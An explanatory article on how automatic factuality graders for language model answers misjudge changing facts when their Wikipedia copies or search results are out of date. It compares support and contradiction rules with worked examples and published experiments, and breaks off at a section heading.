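# How outdated evidence misgrades changing facts in factuality grading

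## What does a factuality grader compare a claim with, and which facts change?

A factuality grader automatically scores the accuracy of an answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The grader splits the answer into short statements, looks up text about each one, and has a language model decide whether that text supports the statement. Researchers use the scores to compare models, and developers also use them to train models.

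Graders exist mainly because human checking is slow and expensive. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have people check one short machine-written biography, and estimated that checking 6,500 would cost $26,000. A grader checks claims without human help, but it relies on a reference text written at a particular time. Many facts change over time, such as who runs a company or how many models a carmaker sells. If the text predates a change, the grader can mark a correct answer wrong and an outdated one right.

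### From a biography to a score

*FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages that most current graders share. First, a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. The grader then retrieves evidence for each claim from Wikipedia, a search engine or another source. Finally, a language model called the checker compares each claim with its evidence and gives a verdict, and the grader turns the verdicts into a score.

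Splitting sentences into claims matters because a single sentence often mixes supported claims with unsupported ones. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of sentences had both kinds.

One sentence from their data shows the procedure. Asked for a biography of the performer Ylona Garcia, a model wrote that she had appeared in three television shows, and spelled out the full name of one of them, *ASAP*. That sentence breaks into eight claims. Human annotators working from English Wikipedia found support for four: that she has appeared in various shows, that she has appeared in *ASAP*, what the letters stand for, and that *ASAP* is a TV show. They found no support for her appearing in the other two shows. The remaining two claims, that those other programs are TV shows, got the label "irrelevant", since they only matter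 if she was in them. Factual precision is then

supported claims / all claims = 4 / 8 = 50%.

The irrelevant claims stay in the denominator (the published scores can be reproduced only if these claims are counted). A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, scored 71.5%.

In the automatic version, the grader fetches five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives the checker only those passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?". The prompt includes no date for the passages or the claim.

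### Support from a source

FActScore does not measure whether a claim is true in the world. Min and colleagues define it relative to a knowledge source, written C, which whoever runs the grader has to choose. For an answer y with the set of atomic claims A, the score is

f(y) = (1 / |A|) × (number of claims a in A that C supports).

They did this because sources disagree, and they thought it more honest to name the source that users trust than to appeal to a single global truth. The definition also assumes that pieces of information in C do not conflict with one another, which holds reasonably well for biographies and Wikipedia. Their C was English Wikipedia as it stood on 1 April 2023. An evidence snapshot is a body of text saved at one moment and used unchanged afterwards, and "supported" here means supported by that snapshot.

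A grader like this follows a support rule, passing a claim only if some retrieved text supports it. A claim can therefore fail either because Wikipedia contradicts it or because Wikipedia has nothing on it. To see how much the second case matters, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that her Wikipedia page did not mention. The cause here was incomplete coverage rather than age, but true claims about events after the snapshot's date fail in the same way.

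Later graders replaced the Wikipedia copy with web search. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of SAFE, a grader that Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE rewrites each claim to stand alone and discards claims that look irrelevant. It then writes a query and runs a Google search, repeating both for five rounds by default, before giving a verdict. This takes about 28 minutes and $0.49 per answer. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) simplifies the procedure by extracting only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction, and using each claim as its own search query. The checker gets up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. The results again have no date field, though a snippet may contain a date.

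In principle, VeriScore has a category for contradicted claims. But in a human study of 320 claims, annotators found that search results supported 176, were inconclusive for 135 and contradicted only 9, so Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and other researchers have used it as a training reward.

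Web search brings a grader's verdicts closer to those of people. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority on 70% of them, and SAFE, which searches the web, on 84%. Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low figure mainly to its reliance on a single page, so the gap does not measure how much an old snapshot lowers agreement. Their own grader, BAFE, reached 89% by checking Wikipedia first and searching the web only for claims that fail that check. An outdated claim that the Wikipedia page still supports therefore never reaches the web search.

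### Four dates in one verdict

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses the claim "Alice is the CEO of Company X" as an example. If Alice ran the company until March 2025 and Bob then took over, whether the claim passes depends on four dates. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" alone shows none of them.

Grading a claim involves four dates. The first is the time the claim is about. For a present-tense claim in an answer to a user's question, that is presumably when the user asked, say June 2025. The second is the date of the evidence, perhaps a Wikipedia copy from January 2025. The third is the date of grading. Someone may grade the June answers in December 2025, when a live search returns different pages than it did in June. The fourth is the date the checker's own knowledge ends, here perhaps mid-2024, because the checker is itself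 a language model trained on text up to some date.

With these dates, an answer naming Bob is correct for June 2025. But the name in the Wikipedia copy is Alice, as it is in whatever the checker has memorized, so the claim fails. The recorded verdict looks the same as it would for an invented name.

Niwa and colleagues attach a reference time to every claim in their Japanese benchmark and tell the checker what it is. They compared 14 earlier benchmarks, including FActScore's, and found that none records a reference time for its labels, though six carry some partial information about time. They point out that without a reference time, a label holds as of whenever the annotator searched. In their own benchmark, 46% of the 85 questions have answers that can change. Stating the time is only a partial fix, since it shifted the scores of some of the six models they tested but not others.

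Changing facts are easier to check in benchmarks of human statements, because a politician's remark comes with the date it was made. The prompts in *TSVer* (2025), a benchmark for checking claims against statistics over time, include this date with the claim. The date of a statement can still differ from the period it describes, as when someone in 2024 talks about unemployment in 2019. Claims extracted from a model's answer often come with neither a statement date nor the period they describe.

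Splitting an answer into claims can also lose a date that the answer contained. For example, the safe statement "As of January 2025, Alice was the CEO" can become the vaguer "Alice was the CEO." Song and colleagues partly guard against this by instructing the extractor to keep modifiers of time and place where they help identify an event, and Niwa and colleagues' pipeline has a step that restores missing temporal relations.

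The date of the checker's own knowledge is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the checker is supposed to judge claims only against the evidence. But its prior knowledge can still affect its verdict. In experiments by Min and colleagues, a checker labeled the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian "supported", although Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. They attribute the error to a strong association between the name and the nationality. The checker was a small open model, and ChatGPT seemed less prone to this. The error didn't come from outdated knowledge, but outdated knowledge of who runs a company could override a newer page in the same way.

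Checkers that do rely on the evidence can also miss its age. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its verifier sometimes accepted outdated evidence without accounting for how recent it was.

### Which facts change, and how fast

A fact is changeable if its correct value can differ between dates. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) sorted the 600 questions in their FreshQA benchmark partly by how quickly the answers change. The answer to a never-changing question, such as which breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping, almost never changes. A slow-changing answer, such as how many vehicle models Tesla offers, typically changes over several years. A fast-changing answer, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film, typically changes within a year or less. A fourth class contains questions with a false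 premise, such as which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he was not allowed to play.

A question can move from one class to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would become a fast-changing question if he married again. Vu and colleagues left out anything likely to change more than once a week, so FreshQA barely covers share prices or live scores.

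By the time Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2024) published the revised version of *FRESHLLMS*, the number of Tesla models had gone from five to six and Pitt's latest film had changed from *Babylon* to *IF*. The Tesla question is classed as slow-changing, but its answer had changed within about a year. "Slow" describes a typical rate, so a particular answer can still go out of date at any time.

The 2024 version also gives accuracy by class for the models of 2023. GPT-4 without search, whose training data mostly ended in 2021, answered 64.3% of never-changing questions correctly under the stricter marking, but only 4.0% of slow-changing and 12.0% of fast-changing ones. With dated search results in its prompt, sorted from oldest to newest, it reached 94.4%, 77.6% and 59.2%. Search greatly improved accuracy, but more errors remained the faster the answers changed. These models are long obsolete,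 and the figures measure how well a model answers questions, not how well a checker grades claims.

A model with outdated data can still be right by luck. Vu and colleagues give the example of asking which series won the latest Emmy for outstanding drama. A model with data up to 2020 might say *Succession*, which won in 2020 and had won again by the time they wrote.

People often ask about facts that change. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, collected real queries to an AI chat assistant and found that most had answers that change, so they had to generate 1,449 extra questions with stable answers to balance their training data. They also compared some gold answers (the reference answers stored with the questions) from popular older benchmarks with the correct answers in 2025. Some answers had changed on a known schedule. For the host of the next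 Winter Olympics, the stored answer was Beijing and the 2025 answer was Milan, which has itself been out of date since those Games ended in February 2026. Others change at irregular intervals, like the Attorney General for England and Wales (Dominic Grieve in the benchmark, Richard Hermer in 2025). The hardest to foresee were changes like the one in Africa's largest economy, from Nigeria to South Africa.

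*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a finer scale. Its dataset, RecencyQA, gives each of 4,031 questions two labels. The recency label is the expected time until the answer changes, in twelve classes from "within an hour" to "never". The stationarity label records whether that expected time is stable (2,910 questions) or depends on the context (1,121 questions). For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table may change every few hours during the Games and not at all between them.

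The labels are estimates. Piryani and colleagues asked a language model 13 times how soon each answer would change and used the majority response. When people labeled 240 of the questions, they agreed with the recency label 76% of the time. In the experiments, six models predicted each question's recency class rather than answering the question. The best, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, predicted the exact class 52% of the time and was within one class 79% of the time. All six were open models, much less capable than the strongest systems of 2026.

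Piryani and colleagues conclude that the task gets harder as answers change more often, but their tables split the scores by stationarity rather than recency class, so the size of that effect is unknown. The evidence on context is firmer. Gemma 3 labeled the same questions in two situations that called for different labels, such as during and between Olympic Games. It was right about 47% of the time in the first situation and 45% in the second, but right in both for only 15% of questions. That figure would be about 21% if its successes in the two situations were independent. The model apparently tends to assign a question the same rate of change regardless of the situation.

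For a grader, the wording of a question can matter as much as its topic. The answer to "Who is the chief executive?" can change, while the answer to "Who was the chief executive in 2022?" is fixed unless the record is later corrected. An old page is good evidence for the second question and risky evidence for the first. The reverse can be true of a recent page, since one that names only today's chief executive does not help with 2022, and a careless checker may mistake it for a contradiction. Even a year is sometimes too coarse, because the dated question has two right answers if the company changed its chief executive in mid-2022.

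### The four outcomes

Suppose a user asks who runs Company X now. A current claim gives the value that is correct when the question is asked (Bob), and a stale claim gives a value that used to be correct (Alice). The grader can pass or fail either claim.

| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Current claim ("Bob is the CEO") | Correct verdict | False penalty |
| Stale claim ("Alice is the CEO") | False reward | Correct verdict |

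A false penalty marks a correct current claim as wrong, and a false reward marks a stale claim as right. Under a support rule, a false penalty occurs whenever the evidence has nothing about Bob. A false reward requires a text that still names Alice, and old text about the company usually does. The grader may also correctly reject a stale claim only because the search found nothing.

The two errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose two biographies make ten claims each and differ in only one, where the first names Bob and the second names Alice. The other nine claims are true and supported. Graded correctly, the first biography scores 100% and the second 90%. Evidence from before March 2025 reverses the scores, which ranks the wrong biography higher but leaves the average at 95%.

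Errors do cancel like this in real graders, although the known example doesn't involve dates. On one set of biographies, a grader that Min and colleagues built on a small open model came within 1.4 percentage points of the average score that humans gave, while one built on ChatGPT was off by 5.1 points. The ChatGPT grader was better at spotting individual unsupported claims, but it mostly erred by passing claims it should have failed, whereas the small model's errors in each direction largely cancelled out.

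## How does a fixed Wikipedia copy misgrade facts that have changed?

Editors revise Wikipedia constantly, but the copy that a grader reads stays as it was on the day someone saved it.

### One changed fact, step by step

The footballer Theo Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 and for Everton in 2020. *Atlas* (2022), a paper about language models that look up text before they answer, uses him as an example. Suppose that in 2020 a user asks two models which club Walcott plays for. One correctly answers Everton, and the other answers Arsenal. A grader built like FActScore then checks both answers against a Wikipedia copy from 2017.

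The grader turns the answers into two claims, "Theo Walcott plays for Everton" and "Theo Walcott plays for Arsenal." It has already split Walcott's page into passages of up to 256 tokens (word fragments), and it fetches the five that best match each claim. For the Everton claim, these probably cover his career at Arsenal, perhaps including a match against Everton. Nothing in them supports the claim, so the checker answers "False". For the Arsenal claim, the passages offer direct support, so the checker answers "True".

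The grader wrongly penalizes the correct answer and rewards the stale one, even though it extracted the claims accurately, retrieved the most relevant passages in the copy, and interpreted them correctly. A more careful checker reading the same passages would reach the same verdicts.

Some of a copy's contents may also be older than its date. Editors might update a club's page before a player's, and a copy made in between would have the new value on the club's page and the old one on the player's. FActScore uses only the subject's own page, so it would miss the new value when grading a claim about the player. Min and colleagues found a similar case that didn't involve outdated information. Wikipedia's page on the newspaper *Românul* listed Zamfir Arbore among its staff, but Arbore's own page didn't mention the job, and an annotator had marked the claim that he worked there as unsupported.

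One version of FActScore adds a second test, which hides each token of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that token is, given the text. A claim has to pass both tests, so fewer false claims are accepted, but a current claim that fails the first test is still rejected.

Comparing a new grader with human annotators may not reveal the problem either. Min and colleagues used a Wikipedia copy from around the time their annotators finished work, so the annotators and the grader relied on nearly the same version. Their agreement is good evidence that the grader was accurate in 2023, but much weaker evidence that it would still be accurate with the same copy several years later.

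### Support and contradiction

FActScore fails any claim that its source doesn't support. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a contradiction rule instead. For a prompt x, an answer y and retrieved text C(x, y), the score is

r(x, y) = 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and C(x, y), and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues' checker compares the whole answer with the retrieved text at once, so a single contradiction reduces the score to 0. They describe a correct answer as one in which the evidence supports all the information, but their formula doesn't lower the score for a statement that the evidence doesn't cover. They use this score for training, but to measure the results on long answers, they count supported claims instead.

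The support rule remains common. The checker in *It's All Training* (2026) labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "inconclusive", but only supported claims add to the score. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of supported claims as part of a training reward.

When a fact has changed, as with Walcott's club, the support rule and the contradiction rule usually make the same mistakes. The 2017 page doesn't support the claim that he "plays for Everton" and also contradicts it, because a footballer normally plays for one club at a time. The rules differ only if the old and new values can both be true. For example, the claim that Walcott "has played for Everton" doesn't conflict with a page about his years at Arsenal, so it would pass under the contradiction rule and fail under the support rule.

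The result is different for events that happened after the copy was made. Wikipedia now has a page on the 2024 floods in Spain, but FActScore's copy from April 2023 can't contain one. Every claim about the floods therefore fails under the support rule, even if it is accurate, while nearly every claim passes under the contradiction rule, including an invented death toll.

Claims that include a date are the least likely to be misgraded, as long as the copy covers that date. "Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017" will always be true, and a 2017 copy supports it. "Walcott played for Everton in 2020" fails under the support rule, because a 2017 page has no information about 2020. It should pass under the contradiction rule, but only if the checker is given the page's date. FActScore's prompt doesn't include that date, and a checker given only a present-tense sentence about Arsenal may find a contradiction.

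The table gives the verdicts under each rule when the checker reads its evidence accurately. The checker compares the Walcott claims with the 2017 copy and the flood claims with the 2023 copy.

| Claim | Is it correct? | Support rule | Contradiction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walcott plays for Everton (asked in 2020) | Yes | Fails | Fails |
| Walcott plays for Arsenal (asked in 2020) | No, stale | Passes | Passes |
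| An accurate detail about the 2024 floods | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| An invented detail about the 2024 floods | No | Fails | Passes |
| Walcott played for Arsenal in 2017 | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| Walcott played for Everton in 2020 | Yes | Fails | Passes if the checker allows for the page's age |
| Walcott played for Arsenal in 2020 | No | Fails if the checker allows for the page's age | Passes |

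Under either rule, the grader has no information about what happened after the copy's date. The support rule counts that gap against the model, and the contradiction rule counts it in the model's favor. The contradiction rule avoids many false penalties, but it also makes recent events the easiest subject to invent details about.

The rules would often disagree. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims by PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In 43% of cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the claim. In another 23%, the evidence against the claim was that Wikipedia didn't mention it. For example, PerplexityAI claimed that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A rule that rejects only contradicted claims would catch the first group and probably pass most of the second. Those claims were mostly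 errors, but as a Wikipedia copy gets older, more of the claims it doesn't mention will be true.

### How fast a copy goes out of date

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how quickly a local copy of a changing source loses accuracy. They were interested in copies of web pages, but the derivation also works for facts. It assumes that each item changes at random at a constant average rate λ, regardless of how long ago it last changed (a Poisson process). The time T until the next change then has the probability density λe^(−λs), and integrating from 0 to t gives the probability that the item has changed by time t:

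P(T ≤ t) = ∫₀ᵗ λe^(−λs) ds = 1 − e^(−λt).

For a large set of changeable facts with the same rate, this is also the expected share that a copy of age t has wrong:

outdated share = 1 − exp(−rate × age).

The share of facts that are out of date in the copy at first grows almost in proportion to the copy's age. It later levels off, because a fact that is already out of date can't add to the share again.

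FActScore's Wikipedia copy dates from April 2023, so in December 2026 it is about 3.7 years old. If the yearly change rate is 20%, meaning that each changeable fact changes once every five years on average, then rate times age is about 0.73. The expected share of changeable facts that the copy has wrong is 1 − exp(−0.73), or about 52%. Cho and Garcia-Molina also derive a formula for how long items have been out of date, which implies that these outdated facts changed about two years before then on average.

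The next table repeats the calculation for other rates and for two older copies that researchers have used.

| Wikipedia copy | Age in December 2026 | 5% a year | 20% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 8 years | 33% | 80% | over 99% |
| December 2021 | 5 years | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| April 2023 | 3.7 years | 17% | 52% | 97% |

Suppose two models each write an answer with 40 claims about the same subject, 10 of them about changeable facts. By the calculation above, about 5 of those facts have changed since April 2023. The first answer is correct throughout. The second is the same except that it gives the old values for the 5 changed facts. The copy supports all the other claims in both answers.

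| | True share of correct claims | Score from the April 2023 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fully current answer | 40 / 40 = 100% | 35 / 40 = 87.5% |
| Answer with 5 stale claims | 35 / 40 = 87.5% | 40 / 40 = 100% |

The grader ranks the stale answer above the current one. If the facts change independently, the number of changed facts would be between three and seven about nine times in ten. The current answer would then score between 82.5% and 92.5%, and the stale one would still score 100%.

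A contradiction rule that grades the whole answer at once penalizes the current answer even more. If the checker finds every conflict, the current answer scores 1 only if none of the ten facts has changed, which has a less than one in a thousand chance of happening. The stale answer agrees with the copy on every point, so it scores 1.

The 20% rate is illustrative, and the assumption that it stays constant is a simplification. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this assumption on data from 270 web sites over more than four months and found that it described changes to pages well. Facts may behave differently. For example, a president with a fixed term is unlikely to leave office in the first year and quite likely to leave in the last. Sometimes a value also changes back, which makes the old copy right again.

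Facts also change at different rates, which lowers the outdated share somewhat. If half of the changeable facts change at 5% a year and the other half at 35%, the average rate is still 20%, but about 45% of them would be outdated in the April 2023 copy instead of 52%. The share is lower because much of the faster group has already changed and can add little more to it.

### What happens when researchers swap the copy

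In an early experiment, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested how much the date of a Wikipedia copy matters. Their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, describes a system that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses them to write an answer. They asked it questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" about 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They ran the questions once with a copy from each date, without retraining the model in between.

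| | Correct for 2016 | Correct for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 copy | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 copy | 12% | 68% |

Lewis and colleagues presented this dependence as an advantage because replacing the copy is enough to update the system. It becomes a weakness in a grader whose copy nobody replaces. However, the experiment measured how well a model answers questions, whereas a checker is given a proposed answer and might recognize it as correct from its own knowledge.

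*Atlas* repeated the test on a larger scale, with 806 questions whose answers differed between 2017 and 2020. The researchers first trained their model on a small set of similar questions with 2017 answers. With a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, the model gave the 2017 answer 57.7% of the time and the 2020 answer 1.5% of the time. After they switched to a 2020 copy, it gave the 2017 answer 10.2% of the time and the 2020 answer 53.1% of the time. A comparison model without retrieval, which had no copy to replace, gave the 2020 answer about 3% of the time.

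In both experiments, the newer copy produced more old answers than the older copy produced new ones. One likely reason is that newer pages still mention previous leaders and clubs, while older pages rarely mention future ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when the *Atlas* researchers trained the model on 2020 answers instead, the newer copy produced old answers 3.5% of the time and the older copy produced new ones 4.2% of the time. Training on old answers probably made the first model more likely to pick them out of newer text.

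A newer copy can even lower a model's score if the gold answers are old. *Atlas* also reports results on Natural Questions, a benchmark made from Google searches collected over a short period. The gold answer to when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham, for example, is 2018, although Ireland won there again in 2022. The fully trained model matched 64.0% of the gold answers with a Wikipedia copy from December 2018, close to the time of the searches, and 59.6% with a copy from December 2021. *RA-DIT* (2023) also found that the 2018 copy, which it describes as common in the literature, works better on this benchmark because its date is close to that of the questions. Researchers who want a high score on Natural Questions therefore have a reason to keep using an old copy.

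In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) tested checkers on VitaminC, a dataset they built from about 200 million Wikipedia revisions. A classifier picked out the edits most likely to alter a fact, and annotators examined about 305,000 of them and confirmed that about 107,000 did. Where possible, annotators wrote two claims for each confirmed edit. The old sentence supports one claim and refutes the other, and the new sentence does the reverse. For example, one edit raised the total sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Toyota had sold fewer than 5 million, and the new one refutes it.

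A checker trained on FEVER, an earlier dataset of claims about Wikipedia, changed its verdict in only 56% of these contrasting cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. A checker that keeps its verdict when the evidence reverses is relying on something else, such as memorized facts or the way people tend to phrase false claims. Schuster and colleagues wanted checkers to follow the page, which helps if the page is current. But if the page dates from 2017, following it more closely makes a checker more consistently wrong about Walcott's club.

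These were small models from 2021, and the researchers gave them the relevant sentence instead of making them search for it. The percentages may not apply to the much larger checkers that graders use now.

Some edits in VitaminC also correct an article when nothing in the world has changed. One article said that spayed animals tend to gain weight, until an editor rewrote the sentence to call this a superstition. A grader that uses a copy made before the edit would mark a model wrong for agreeing with the later version.

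### Why researchers still freeze the evidence

Researchers still have good reasons to use a fixed copy. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained models to write more accurate long answers, using scores from a grader that searched a Wikipedia copy from 20 December 2021. They acknowledge that Wikipedia covers less than Google Search, but they chose it because it cost less and gave them full control over the search.

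To check what they lost by giving up web search, Huang and Chen compared their grader with SAFE, the Google-based grader it imitates. The two graders' counts of supported claims per answer had a correlation of 0.93, and their counts of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82. They concluded that the switch made very little difference.

These correlations are reassuring about average scores but less so about changed facts, because wrong verdicts in opposite directions can cancel out in a count. Longer answers also tend to have more supported and more unsupported claims, which raises both correlations. If only a few claims in the test concerned facts that had changed since 2021, the grader could have misjudged all of them with little effect on either correlation. The correlation is lower for unsupported claims, the group that would include any true claims the grader wrongly penalized.

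A fixed copy also makes scores repeatable, whereas live search results change over time. This helps most when researchers compare two versions of a model with the same knowledge, because both versions lose roughly the same points to outdated evidence.

Comparisons between older and newer models are riskier. A model with more recent training data knows about more changes that the copy lacks, so it should receive more false penalties than its predecessor. Its score could fall, or rise less than it should, because its knowledge is more current. None of the experiments above measured the size of this effect.

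Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, kept FActScore's method but replaced its 2023 copy of Wikipedia with newly collected pages. Their dataset covers 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, including the 2024 Spanish floods. For each subject, they saved its own page and the top ten Wikipedia search results. For the least-known subjects, they also saved pages that link to the subject's own page. Storing these pages with the dataset lets other researchers repeat the evaluation.

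The extra pages filled some of the gaps. For example, GPT-5's claim that Tropical Storm Edouard had brought localized flooding failed against the storm's own page but passed once the grader also had the search results. Adding search results didn't always raise scores, though. On cars, GPT-5's factual precision fell from 67% with the main page alone to 61% with both. Braslavski and colleagues didn't test the 2023 copy for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much the newer text improved the verdicts.

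They also warn that a static source may be a poor choice for subjects that change over time. They describe rivers, disasters and cars as fairly stable, but did not check how often facts about them change. Cars are the most doubtful of the three because manufacturers release new versions and sales totals keep growing, as in the Prius example. The new pages are also an evidence snapshot, which started going out of date the day the researchers collected them.

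## What happens when search results carry different dates?

Instead of relying on an old Wikipedia copy, a grader can search the web each time it checks a claim. It can then find newer pages that the copy lacks, but older pages are still online too. Suppose again that Bob replaced Alice as head of Company X in March 2025. A search that December might return the company's announcement about Bob, a 2023 interview with Alice, and an undated directory that still lists Alice. These results are mixed-date evidence, meaning that pages from different times give different values for the same fact.

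### Why live search returns old pages

Publishers rarely take a page down because one fact on it has changed, so search results can be old. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 product-ranking queries on consumer electronics and 100 on cars, and looked for a date on up to ten Google results per query. Among the pages with a date, the median age was 130 days for electronics and 493 days for cars. If facts change at an illustrative rate of 20% a year, about 7% of the changeable facts on a 130-day-old page would be wrong, and about 24% on a 493-day-old page.

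The researchers' program searched each page's metadata and visible text but found a usable date for only 61.5% of the electronics pages and 44.3% of the car pages. The pages without usable dates could be older or newer than these medians suggest. AI search tools tend to cite somewhat newer pages. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) gives median ages from 5.1 months for Claude to 8.0 months for ChatGPT, again counting only citations with usable dates.

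Even a visible date can mislead, because it may record when someone collected the page rather than when its contents last changed. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found that collection dates could push open models towards an older answer.

Old pages also match the wording of a query about as well as new ones. A 2021 page about Tottenham Hotspur's head coach uses much the same words as a current page, apart from the coach's name. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects 19 re-rankers, which are models that reorder search results to put the most useful ones first. For each query, each re-ranker received one passage with the current answer and 50 without it, all with timestamps. Of the wrong passages ranked above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. The others were current but didn't answer the question.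 These percentages partly depend on how many of the 50 wrong passages were outdated.

Some queries asked for "the most recent" coach, while others only implied this with the present tense. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the best re-ranker on the first kind, did noticeably worse on the second, although several others did slightly better. Claims from a model's answer usually resemble the second kind.

Claims may also be harder to search for than questions, because a claim already contains a value. When VeriScore searches for "Alice is the CEO of Company X", the results will favor pages that call Alice the CEO, and most of those are old. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example from August 2026, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO of PayPal. A model with live search was asked to check whether Alex Chriss was the CEO. It searched for Chriss's name on PayPal's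 site and endorsed the claim, citing an old article.

### Old and new versions in one search engine

This problem is hard to measure on the live web because results keep changing and nobody has marked which pages are outdated. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore built a set of questions and a matching mock search engine for *HoH*.

Comparing monthly Wikipedia snapshots from June to November 2024 produced about 3.7 million pairs of old and new sentences. Most of the edits didn't change a fact. Simple rules removed spelling corrections, common rewordings and similar edits, which left about 943,000 pairs. A small language model, trained on about 2,000 human-labeled pairs, then cut these to about 134,000. In tests, the model recognized factual changes with 96.8% accuracy.

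For each remaining pair, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a question with two answers, one from each sentence. One question was about who currently holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The answer is Lord de Mauley in the June snapshot and Lord Ashton of Hyde in the July one. After further automatic checks, the collection had 96,124 questions. When a fact changed again in a later month, the researchers updated the answer and kept the previous one as an outdated answer.

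Reviewers checked 500 of the questions and found very few faults, but some questions are still ambiguous. One asks what the median income in Otago, New Zealand, "was". The old answer is $30,000 and the new one is $39,100. Each figure presumably belongs to a particular year, and the question doesn't name one, so the older figure isn't clearly wrong.

The mock search engine holds 219,463 documents, including current and earlier versions of the articles. Its basic ranking method, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Optional date weighting lowers a document's score as it gets older, following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. The researchers tested the search engine on 10,000 questions, with and without date weighting. The table shows how often the results included at least one document of each kind.

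| | Has the current answer | Has an outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5, no date weighting | 87.1% | 88.4% |
| Top 5, date weighting | 70.2% | 49.5% |
| Top 50, no date weighting | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Top 50, date weighting | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Without date weighting, outdated documents reached the top five slightly more often than current ones. Date weighting removed many of the outdated documents, but it also removed the current answer for about one question in six, probably because a document can be correct without being new. For example, the document that names Lord Ashton dates from July, so in a November search, date weighting could push it below less relevant documents with later dates.

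A stronger preference for recent text loses even more of the current answers. Ouyang and colleagues also tested methods that pick out short passages from the documents. An ordinary method put a passage with the current answer in the top five for 73% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 55%. MRAG, which is designed to take time into account, cut the outdated figure to 6%, but the current figure fell to 32%. With TempRALM, another such method, the outdated figure was 24% and the current figure was 47%.

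An and colleagues found a similar loss when they tested TempRALM on ordinary questions, after giving the passages random dates. TempRALM raised the ranking score for changing facts from 62 to 78 out of 100, but lowered the score for ordinary questions from 61 to 40. The same re-ranker avoided most of this loss when given a carefully optimized instruction, scoring 79 on changing facts and 59 on ordinary questions.

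### Passing or failing a claim

We can use the retrieval figures to infer what a very simple grader would do, though Ouyang and colleagues tested how well models answer questions, not how well they check claims.

Suppose the grader checks a current claim and a stale claim for each question against the top five documents, ignoring their dates and applying its rule literally. Under the support rule, a claim passes if any document has the same answer, so a single document with the outdated answer is enough to pass the stale claim. Under the contradiction rule, a claim fails if any document has the other claim's answer, so that same document is enough to fail the current claim.

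| Rule | Error | No date weighting | Date weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | False penalty | 12.9% | 29.8% |
| Support | False reward | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Contradiction | False penalty | 88.4% | 49.5% |
| Contradiction | False reward | 12.9% | 29.8% |

The two rules usually make the same mistakes about a changed fact when the evidence comes from a fixed copy, but opposite mistakes when it carries mixed dates. The support rule's errors are mostly stale claims that pass because an old page still supports them, while the contradiction rule's are mostly current claims that fail because an old page conflicts with them. Without date weighting, the top five results contained both the old and current answers in at least 75% of cases, so the support rule would pass both claims and the contradiction rule would fail both. Under either rule, date weighting makes the more common error less frequent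 and the other more frequent.

The percentages are not estimates for live search, because the collection has an outdated version for every question, whereas Google normally returns only the latest version of a Wikipedia page. Ouyang and colleagues also point out that outdated pages on the real web come from many sources and differ more from one another. A real checker may detect which document is newer, so it could make far fewer errors than this simple grader.

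### What one outdated passage does

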